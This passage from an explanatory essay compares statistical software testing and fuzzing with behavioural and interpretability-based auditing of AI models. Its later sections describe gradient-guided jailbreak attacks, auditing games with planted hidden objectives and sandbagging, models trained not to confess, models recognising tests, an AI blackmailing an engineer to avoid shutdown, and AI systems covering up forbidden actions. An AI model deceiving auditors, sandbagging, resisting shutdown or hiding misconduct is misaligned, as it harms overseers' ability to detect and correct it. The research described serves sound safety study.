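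Testing takes much less time for a system that seldom has to act, because testers can skip the waits between inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that normally receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. Skipping the waits doesn't help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second.

Testing can also support less extreme reliability claims. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives tables for software that acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a reactor. To support a claim that such software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, it has to handle 30,000 simulated emergencies without failing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case,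 though unlikely to be practical in every case.

Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the drop in the failure rate. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

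Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

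Confirming that separately written versions of a program fail independently takes as much testing as measuring their combined reliability directly. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If these failures were independent, the versions would almost never fail together. But if they failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of producing no shared failures.

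### What prior evidence can contribute

Engineers usually know more about a program than its test results. They may know how its developers worked, for example, or how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that each kind of evidence can support dependability requirements only up to a limit. Combining several kinds supports a stronger claim, but it often still falls short of what real applications need by several orders of magnitude.

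A small calculation shows why. Suppose that, before any tests, engineers are 90% sure a program has no bug that could make it fail. If it does have one, they expect it to fail once in 10,000 uses. A program with that bug would pass 30,000 tests only about 5% of the time, so if the program passes them all, the probability that it has the bug falls from 10% to about half a percent:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0055

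Here the prior evidence and the tests together support a conclusion that neither could support alone. If the bug instead caused a failure only once in a billion uses, a program with the bug would pass all 30,000 tests 99.997% of the time, so the probability that the program has the bug would stay at about 10%. The engineers' confidence would then depend almost entirely on whether they could justify the original 90% probability that the program doesn't have the bug.

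Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe good development practice as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no relevant bugs, rather than for a particular failure rate. They also found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators should do, given that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are so often wrong.

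Requirements have become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was supposed to fail at most once in 10⁷ demands. For a reactor proposed about 20 years later, the limit was once in 10⁹. Computers have also become much faster, so testers can simulate far more demands. But Littlewood and Strigini observe that after enough tests, the main doubt becomes whether the harness and the oracle work properly, and running more tests with the same harness and oracle can't settle that.

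They say the limit on what testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They reject the idea of a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though others often attribute it to them.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula 3/*n* assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ladkin describes critical software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. A customer might study a long record of failure-free operation in which that combination never occurred. If the customer's own equipment occasionally produces it, the software will keep failing, even though the two patterns of use otherwise match.

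The software's surroundings during testing have to match those in use, as do its inputs. In another of Ladkin's examples, a developer had deliberately tried to avoid making some software depend on GPS, the satellite navigation system, and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Tests without a jammer would not have revealed this, however many were run.

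A fuzzer's inputs usually look nothing like ordinary use, so its clean runs can bound the failure rate only for inputs of the kind it generates. The runs also have to be independent. Testing tools ran the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times, but those executions may have come from only a few hundred frames of video, so it would be a mistake to treat three divided by five million as a bound on the failure rate.

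The program must also stay the same. Littlewood and Wright, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, note that developers of such software normally have to remove every fault they know about, so a failure during testing leads to a new version. Because the fix may introduce another bug, the most cautious approach is to restart the count of passes from zero. When Regehr had Codex repair the C compiler that Anthropic's agents had written, only the test programs he ran after the last of the 11 fixes could count. About 200,000 programs from YARPGen passed, which bounds the failure rate at one in about 67,000 such programs.

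A program's behaviour can change as it runs, even if its code stays the same, because its state changes. Poppler's faulty counter had to increase 4.3 billion times before anything went wrong. A fuzzer that restarts the program every few milliseconds tests only how it behaves just after starting, no matter how many times the fuzzer runs it.

Ladkin argues that a single test of an operating system must include everything that happens between startup and shutdown. That sequence of events probably never occurs twice, so nobody can show that future use will resemble past use. He concludes that establishing an operating system's reliability from past use is close to infeasible. However, an annex to the safety standard IEC 61508 calls this approach particularly appropriate for operating systems.

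Finally, passing tests limit a program's possible failure rate only if someone or something notices every failure. Miller's oracle detected only crashes and hangs, so it would have passed a compiler that ran normally but produced the wrong output. A million passes with that oracle put an upper bound on the rate of crashes and hangs, but not on the rate of wrong answers.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

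This reasoning also assumes that nobody is trying to make the program fail. The web server in GitHub's example crashes only when a request has a padding of 4,312. If the padding were a random 32-bit number, the server would fail once in 4.3 billion requests. It would almost certainly pass a million random tests, and the resulting bound of three failures in a million would be correct, but an attacker who knew the number could crash the server with every request.

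A low failure rate means that few inputs cause a failure, or that ordinary users seldom send them. Security depends on whether an attacker could find even one such input. Passing more random tests lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't rule out a bad input until the tests have covered every possible input.

Clean fuzzing runs give some assurance against attackers who use the same fuzzer in the same way. If *n* independent inputs have produced no failure, the failure rate is probably at most 3/*n*, so such an attacker would need at least *n*/3 inputs on average to cause a failure. After three billion clean runs, that means at least a billion inputs. This estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who reads the code. The value that crashed OpenBSD was one among billions, but a reader could calculate it from how the system compares positions.

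### What a fuzzer's record implies about the unseen

Besides passes and failures, a fuzzer records information, some of which can be used to estimate what it has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of species. Each input is like a caught animal, and each distinct behaviour, such as a path through the program, is like a species. If many behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

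The Good–Turing estimator makes this precise. Turing developed it during the Second World War while breaking Enigma codes, according to his colleague I. J. Good. It estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour:

behaviours seen exactly once / inputs tried

Suppose a fuzzer has run a program on a million inputs, which took 4,000 different paths, 200 of them exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input will take a new path is 200 / 1,000,000, or one in 5,000. This makes sense because if one of the million inputs were set aside at random, the chance that none of the others took its path would be exactly 200 in a million.

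*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if the fuzzer has found no errors, this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals one. An error would itself be a new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. Böhme uses the estimate to assess residual risk, the risk that remains after a fuzzing campaign has found no errors.

In this example, 3/*n* gives a much smaller upper bound on the error rate, three in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop. At a thousand inputs a second, a fuzzer with a one-in-5,000 chance of reaching a new path on each input finds one about every five seconds, so it is too early to stop. If the estimate drops to one in a billion, the next new path will take more than 11 days on average.

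However, this estimate of the chance that the next input will show new behaviour is a poor guide to how much of the program remains untested. For example, a fuzzer may be unable to get past the checksum in a PNG file. After a few million inputs, it may have triggered each kind of rejection many times and nothing else. No behaviour has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That is nearly right for the next input, which has almost no chance of passing the check, but most of the program is still untested. The estimate also assumes that inputs are always generated in the same way, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer changes how it generates them whenever it finds something new. If it gets past the checksum, its chance of finding new behaviour will suddenly rise.

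Even a very long record of passed tests applies only to the generator that produced those tests. After LLVM became immune to Csmith, for example, a less restricted version of Csmith still found a new miscompilation. Even-Mendoza and colleagues mention that LLVM has reportedly become immune to YARPGen too.

### Each new bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that running a fuzzer on more machines works well for finding the same bugs sooner but badly for finding additional ones. With twice as many machines, a tester can find all the known bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

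If each additional bug found per day requires twice as many machines, a tester who finds ten bugs a day with one machine needs 32 machines to find 15 and 1,024 to find 20. This happens because some bugs are far rarer than others. YARPGen's developers described a pattern in which each bug takes a hundred times as many tests to find as the one before.

The result is partly good news for defenders, because an attacker with the same fuzzer and ten times as many machines can rediscover known bugs ten times faster but will find only a few that the defender hasn't. A better fuzzer or a different method can change this, as the language models did for Firefox.

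### Certifying a compiler with a million random programs

Companies that build safety-critical systems want assurance that their compiler works. Compiler vendors often buy a commercial test suite and advertise that they used it. Regehr considered this a minimal form of certification, because even a badly broken compiler can pass a fixed set of tests. He suggested that vendors instead advertise that their compiler had correctly translated a million programs from Csmith. He guessed that no C compiler at the time except CompCert could do it, and CompCert didn't support all of the C that Csmith generates by default.

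The objection Regehr heard most clearly was that a random test can suddenly reveal an old bug just before a release. He proposed fixing the seed of Csmith's random generator so that everyone gets the same million programs. Readers of his proposal pointed out that even a small change to Csmith would produce a completely different set, so vendors would have little reason to move to a better version.

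Using a fixed set of test programs also undermines the statistics. If a compiler passed a million fresh programs, that would support an upper bound of three failures in a million, at least for programs like those Csmith generates. But if a vendor repairs the compiler until it passes a million known programs, those programs are no longer an independent sample, and the bound doesn't apply. The vendor could use the fixed set for repairs, then test the finished compiler on a million programs that nobody has seen.

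Others doubted that the bugs mattered. One reader preferred a good compiler with new features to a perfect one and was happy to work around an occasional bug. Another reader's company already compiled every program with at least three compilers and compared the results automatically, so it cared more about the time developers lost to compiler bugs than about wrong answers. It had used Csmith, found a few bugs and stopped. Regehr believed that real code could trigger most of Csmith's bugs but conceded that he couldn't prove it. He also suspected that companies saw Csmith as an unlimited demand on their engineers' time, since nobody knew how many bugs there were. He had hoped that one prominent vendor would start using it and force the others to follow, but none had done so by the time he wrote.

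### What reading and proof can rule out

Sampling can't show that no failing input exists, but an argument about the code can. Dijkstra gives a small example with two variables, *r* and *dd*:

```
dd := dd / 2;
if dd <= r then r := r - dd
```

Suppose that 0 ≤ *r* < *dd* at the start. After the first line halves *dd*, *r* is less than twice the new *dd*. If *r* is now at least *dd*, the second line subtracts *dd* from it, which brings it below *dd* but not below 0. Otherwise, *r* is already less than *dd*, and the second line does nothing. Either way, 0 ≤ *r* < *dd* at the end. This argument covers every such pair of starting values, however unlikely, including any an attacker might choose.

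The rule that *r* is less than *dd* depends on the division being exact. On most computers, dividing the integer 5 by 2 gives 2. If *dd* is 5 and *r* is 4, the program changes both to 2, so *r* is no longer less than *dd*. The rule fails whenever *dd* is odd and *r* is one less than *dd*.

A tester who tried a few small numbers would soon notice the problem. But if *dd* is a random number up to 2³² and *r* a random smaller one, only about one pair in 370 million fails, so a million random tests would probably all pass. The proof would also miss the problem, because it relies on a false assumption. A careful reader could find it by asking whether *dd* can be odd.

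Proofs about real programs have the same weakness on a larger scale. A specification may be wrong or incomplete. The newsletter on Dijkstra's remark points out that it may also rely on a false assumption, such as that no other program is writing to the same file.

The newsletter's example has a wrong specification. The function should find the element just before *x* in a list, or the last element if *x* comes first. The specification requires *x* to be first whenever the result equals the last element. But in the list *a*, *r*, *x*, *r*, the element before *x* is *r*, which is also the last element, and *x* is third. The proof tool Dafny rejected the code, and the newsletter's writer noticed the mistake only when checking the article for errors.

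The newsletter also argues that testing is more useful than proof when effort is limited. A few tests may reveal a real bug, while an unfinished proof often produces only a warning of a possible one. Dafny, for example, reported a possible error with an empty list because it could not prove that the list had to contain *x*.

A person reading code without a proof tool can also rule out whole classes of failure. If every write to an array comes after a check against the array's length, no input can make the program write past the end. This holds only if the reader has found every write and the checks still exist when the program runs, unlike in mruby, where the compiler had deleted one.

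Testers at least know how many tests a program has passed. No comparable figure exists for how far to trust a proof or a careful reading. Bugs do turn up in verified software, usually outside what the proof covered. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

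## Behavioural testing and internal understanding of AI models

Testing an AI model has the limitation Dijkstra described. If the model behaves well on a million prompts, the developer can conclude only that it rarely misbehaves on prompts of that kind. To claim that it will never deliberately deceive anyone, the developer would need an argument that also covers untested prompts. Researchers disagree about whether they can produce such an argument, and about how many flaws they can find without one.

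### Who holds which view

Some researchers look for flaws in models much as a fuzzer looks for bugs, by searching inputs at scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. Like a fuzzing campaign, their system had a generator, a target and an oracle. The argument for this approach is mostly that it finds many flaws, and hardly anyone claims that a run that found none would prove a model safe.

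Others think that only knowledge of a model's internals can show that a flaw is absent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that working out what models are thinking is overridingly important. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Jurczyk did roughly this with the Windows registry, though he knew that people had designed it.

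Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams* that average performance isn't enough to support a safety claim such as "this model will never lie". Machine learning normally deals with expected performance over some distribution of inputs, but such a claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. Olah also warns against starting with a hypothesis and looking for support inside the network. In an image model, for example, a simple test for "dog" can succeed at a layer that has only detected snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog very well.

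Many researchers hold views between relying on behavioural testing and relying on internal understanding. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need access to a model's internals and information about how its developers built it. But they want that access partly so that auditors can run stronger attacks and retrain the model to see what it can do, neither of which requires understanding how the model works.

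Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has become less ambitious about it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that their team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on safety problems and measuring whether its methods help. According to a course outline from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, Nanda thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several.

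Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work and now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months. But Lindsey doesn't conclude that testing behaviour is enough. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring only what they write may catch fewer problems.

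The methods these groups use have rough counterparts in software:

| Method | What the tester uses | Nearest counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The model's inputs and outputs | Black-box fuzzing, or testing by hand |
| Gradient-guided search | Numbers from inside the model, without knowing what they represent | Coverage-guided fuzzing |
| Analysis of internal features | An account of what parts of the model compute | Manual audit of a compiled program |

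### Enumerative safety

The most ambitious plan for using a model's internals is often called enumerative safety. Researchers would list and check every feature of a model, then conclude that it has no mechanism for some harmful behaviour. A feature is something the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) sets out the argument for this plan and describes the main obstacle to it.

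If each neuron stood for exactly one feature, listing the neurons would list the features. But a network can store more features than it has neurons, provided that only a few are active at once. This is called superposition. One of the paper's small networks stores five features in two dimensions by arranging them like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If one feature is fully active, with strength 1, a reading along each of the other directions gives roughly:

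Two nearest directions: cos 72° ≈ 0.31

Two furthest directions: cos 144° ≈ −0.81

The network discards most of this interference by treating negative and small positive values as zero. But a researcher cannot tell from a reading of 0.31 alone whether the second feature is weakly present or its neighbour is strongly present.

Researchers can try to recover the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Nobody knows in advance how long the list should be, and *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests it might have to be a thousand or more times longer than the list of neurons. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing the activity at one layer of a language model with the reconstruction from an autoencoder of the time usually made the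 model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Those autoencoders left out so much that a feature's absence from their lists can't establish that the model lacks it.

Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Even a complete list of features would leave a lot of work, because a harmful behaviour could come from a combination of features that each look innocent. The OpenBSD flaw similarly came from two mistakes that were harmless on their own, even though the developers could read every line of the code.

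Some people have recently found the plan more promising. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata retrained an old image model, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to its design. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but in the new version 99–100% were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI interpreted about 1.7% of the neurons it studied.

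Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons coming to detect additional, related patterns as they learn. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated patterns.

The news site newsroomamerica.com (2026) quotes critics of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, since knowing what a neuron responds to is much easier than knowing how millions of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For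 enumerative safety, the unexplained part matters most. In a network with a million units, an unexplained 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 units where a flaw could be.

### Search guided by gradients

A tester can also use a model's internals without trying to explain them. For each number in an input, such as the brightness of a pixel, software can calculate how much a small change would raise or lower the model's score for a particular answer. These rates of change are called the gradient. If the rates are *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, and the tester changes the numbers by *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, then for small changes:

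change in score ≈ *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*d*ₙ

Suppose the tester may change each number by at most *e*, to keep the picture looking the same. The best choice is to change every number by *e* in whichever direction raises the score. If all the rates have the same size *g*, this gives a much bigger effect than choosing the directions at random:

Following the gradient: *e* × *g* × *n*

Random directions, typically: *e* × *g* × √*n*

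A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a guided change has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one. A random change would have to land 39 standard deviations from the average to get even a tenth of the guided effect, which is practically impossible.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this method on a photograph of a panda. After a change too small to see, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Searching text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount, so the tester uses the gradient to suggest replacements and then runs the model to see which work. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this approach to find text that made openly available models ignore their safety training.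 Some of it also worked on commercial models whose internals the team could not see.

Gradient-based testing, like coverage-guided fuzzing, uses information from inside the system without requiring the tester to understand how the system works. But a gradient contains more information than AFL's coverage record, because it estimates the effect of every possible small change to the input before the tester tries any of them.

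Some understanding of a model's internals can help explain why these attacks succeed. In a network without superposition, the output for one feature depends only on that feature. With superposition, it also depends slightly on many unrelated features, and an attacker can change each of them a little in the most damaging direction. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much of real models' vulnerability superposition accounts for, because there are other good explanations.

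### Borrowing coverage from software testing

Ordinary code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the network carries out essentially the same calculations for every input. Processing a single photograph can run every line of the program, so researchers who wanted the benefits of coverage feedback had to measure something else.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activity exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input, and combined it with differential testing. DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and uses gradients to change an input until one network disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including cases where a network for self-driving cars would have steered into a guard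 rail.

In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) kept the fuzzer's loop but changed what counts as "new". Their tool records the activity of a set of neurons as a list of numbers, and keeps an input if its list is far enough from every earlier one. It found inputs that made a network produce invalid numbers, and inputs on which a network disagreed with a copy that stored its numbers less precisely. Both kinds of failure are easy to detect automatically, much like a crash or a disagreement between compilers.

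These successes didn't show that coverage was responsible. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified existing attack methods to reward inputs that activated more varied neurons. Higher neuron coverage led to fewer defects found, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular answers.

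Code coverage has done better in ordinary programs, where Böhme and colleagues found that a fuzzer's bug count correlated closely with its coverage. Neuron coverage probably does worse because it is too easy to satisfy. A few varied inputs might activate every neuron in a network of 1,000, but the neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off. Reaching an unexplored branch of a program runs code that has never run before, whereas activating one more neuron may not change what the network does.

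### Automated and manual red-teaming

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla and colleagues compared manual and automated attacks on language models. They used data from 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges on Crucible, a security challenge website. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation did best where the attacker had to work systematically through many possibilities. Manual attackers were sometimes faster on challenges that needed a creative idea, and when they succeeded, they often took about a fifth of the time.

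Only 5.2% of the users, or about 87 people, automated their attacks. They chose to do so, and people who can write such programs may also be better at attacking models by hand, so the difference of 22 percentage points probably overstates the benefit of automation. Each challenge also had a definite goal, so the attackers knew when they had succeeded. Finding a flaw that nobody has described is harder, because the tester has to recognise it as well as trigger it.

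### Auditing games

Researchers study that harder problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams different kinds of access to a model with a planted objective, and three teams found it. Taylor and colleagues ran another game that year in which the planted flaw was sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

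A person can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to show which tools made the difference. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They built three agents:

- An investigator, with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data, solved the game designed by Marks and colleagues in 13% of its attempts.
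- An evaluation agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read through many transcripts to pick them out.

The investigator tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised its success rate to 42%. If the copies had been independent, ten of them would have included at least one success about 75% of the time:

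1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

If the system used that many copies, they were probably making some of the same mistakes, or the system had trouble recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. This is evidence for examining a model's internals, but it comes from a single model, which the researchers had also used while developing the agent.

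### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), tested many more models and got a different result. The team planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The behaviours include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team trained each behaviour into the model with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. After the more effective method, the models confessed on about 1–2% of test prompts, according to the team's summary.

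The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With 13 set-ups and 16 runs on each model, the experiment involved 11,648 audits. These are some of the average success rates:

| Added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
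|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many generated versions | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in many versions | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, in many versions | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

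The three best tools all tested the model's behaviour without examining its internals, but they depended on a second model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the agent never used it.

Tools that examined the models' internals helped only with the easier targets. With the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for behaviours planted with documents, but made almost no difference for behaviours planted through conversations. After the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points in both groups.

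A tool can lower the score by distracting the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent could also fail to use good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features in this model related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

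The benchmark measures a tool together with a particular agent, so a human expert or a stronger agent might get more from the same features. Still, the internal tools sometimes made a large difference. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. It found the bias in 14 runs with another internal tool, which describes the model's activity in ordinary language, but in 15 with each of two tools that worked from outside the model.

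As with software, different methods were better at finding different flaws. The agent noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs when it chatted with the model, but in only 37 when it had Petri's transcripts. For models that agree with users who are wrong, it noticed the flaw in 17 runs by chatting and in 41 with the transcripts. An auditor who compared only the overall averages would miss these differences and conclude that Petri didn't help.

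### What planted flaws can measure

Planting flaws lets researchers calculate the share that an audit finds, which is impossible when nobody knows how many flaws there are. But as with the artificial bugs in LAVA-M, the method of planting can favour particular tools. In AuditBench, asking a model to continue raw text found 86.6% of the behaviours the team had planted with documents and protected with the weaker training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this fits how those models were trained. A flaw that arose in some other way might not show up in raw text.

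Deliberately planting flaws in a model may also make them easier for internal tools to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others, who found that training a model on one narrow topic leaves clear traces in its internal activity. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more thinly. The internal tools performed poorly in AuditBench despite this possible advantage, so the results are more discouraging than they look, at least for an agent of the quality tested.

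The success rates also don't account for false alarms. Every audit had a real behaviour to find, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In practice, an auditor has to consider that nothing may be wrong, and someone has to check each report. Anthropic included harmless models in a smaller test, in which a human auditor worked with an automated agent to examine three models trained as saboteurs and two ordinary ones. The auditor put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each ordinary model. Random guessing would sort all five correctly once in 32 tries. But the saboteurs did not try to hide, so the test shows only that the audit can catch an obvious case.

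For a developer who finds nothing, the important number is how often the audit would have missed a flaw. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a flaw, and suppose, generously, that the audit never raises a false alarm. After one clean audit, the chance is:

(0.1 × 0.778) / (0.1 × 0.778 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

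With the best tool on the easiest models, the same calculation gives about 1.5%. The developer can't tell which figure applies without knowing how the flaw arose and how well the model hides it.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Evidence from flaws that arose naturally is scarcer, and some of it favours behavioural search. The red-teaming agent that Bricken and colleagues built helped reveal that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other for long enough, they very often ended up expressing spiritual bliss. Noticing this required no understanding of the model's internals, and a researcher examining its internal features would have had little reason to look for it.

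Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case in which work on a model's internals exposed a weakness in behavioural tests. Nanda and colleagues recount that its measured rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, so Lindsey's team altered its internal activity to suppress that recognition and ran tests again. Some misbehaviour returned. The team still judged the model by its behaviour, but used its internals to make the test more informative.

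Such help may be more necessary with later models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are a reason to expect monitors to miss things, but they don't show that internal analysis has caught what monitors missed.

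Much of the recent work Lindsey describes begins after someone has seen a model misbehave. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was thinking, or what in its situation led it to act that way. Miller's students similarly traced their crashes back to the code in 1988.

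## Where the comparison between programs and AI models breaks down

The history of software testing is a guide to AI models only where programs and models fail in similar ways. They differ in at least six respects, and these differences don't all favor the same side of the dispute between automated testing and human comprehension.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A sanitizer can report a memory error regardless of the circumstances, but harmful or deceptive answers have no fixed signature to detect. A paragraph about a poison may be fine in a reply to a toxicologist and dangerous in another conversation. Each case therefore has to be judged in context, and when there are thousands of replies, another language model usually does the judging.

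An automatic rater's mistakes matter more when the failure is rare. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a post about Google's models, describes running automatic raters on replies to 50,000 real user prompts and notes that many of the flagged replies were probably harmless. If one reply in 100,000 were harmful and the rater wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, a sample of 50,000 would produce about 50 false alarms and contain, on average, 0.5 harmful replies.

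The judge can also have the same blind spots as the model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. One method they used to choose good replies for training was a preference model, which scores replies and which Anthropic also used in ordinary training. This worked worse than asking a language model to check one stated rule, that the assistant had not misbehaved in the way the dilemma tempted it to. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in these situations. Differential testing would likewise miss a bug shared by all the compilers being compared.

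The need for someone to judge the results weakens the case for testing behaviour, but it isn't unique to AI. Anyone looking for logic bugs has the same trouble, because the rules differ from program to program. Looking inside the model doesn't remove the need for a judge either. A researcher who finds a feature that seems to represent deception has to check it against cases where the model was deceptive, and someone has to decide which cases those are.

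### Failures that may be endless

Klees and colleagues could count the bugs in cxxfilt because each fix stopped a particular group of inputs from crashing the program. Nobody can count a model's flaws this way, because retraining rarely corrects its responses to one group of inputs without changing its other responses. Perez and colleagues collected tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot, but those replies might have come from a single flaw or from thousands.

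It isn't clear which prompts count as failures, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a bad answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that this probability is small but above zero for many prompts, including some that the model nearly always refuses. The number of failing prompts therefore depends on how many times the tester tries each one.

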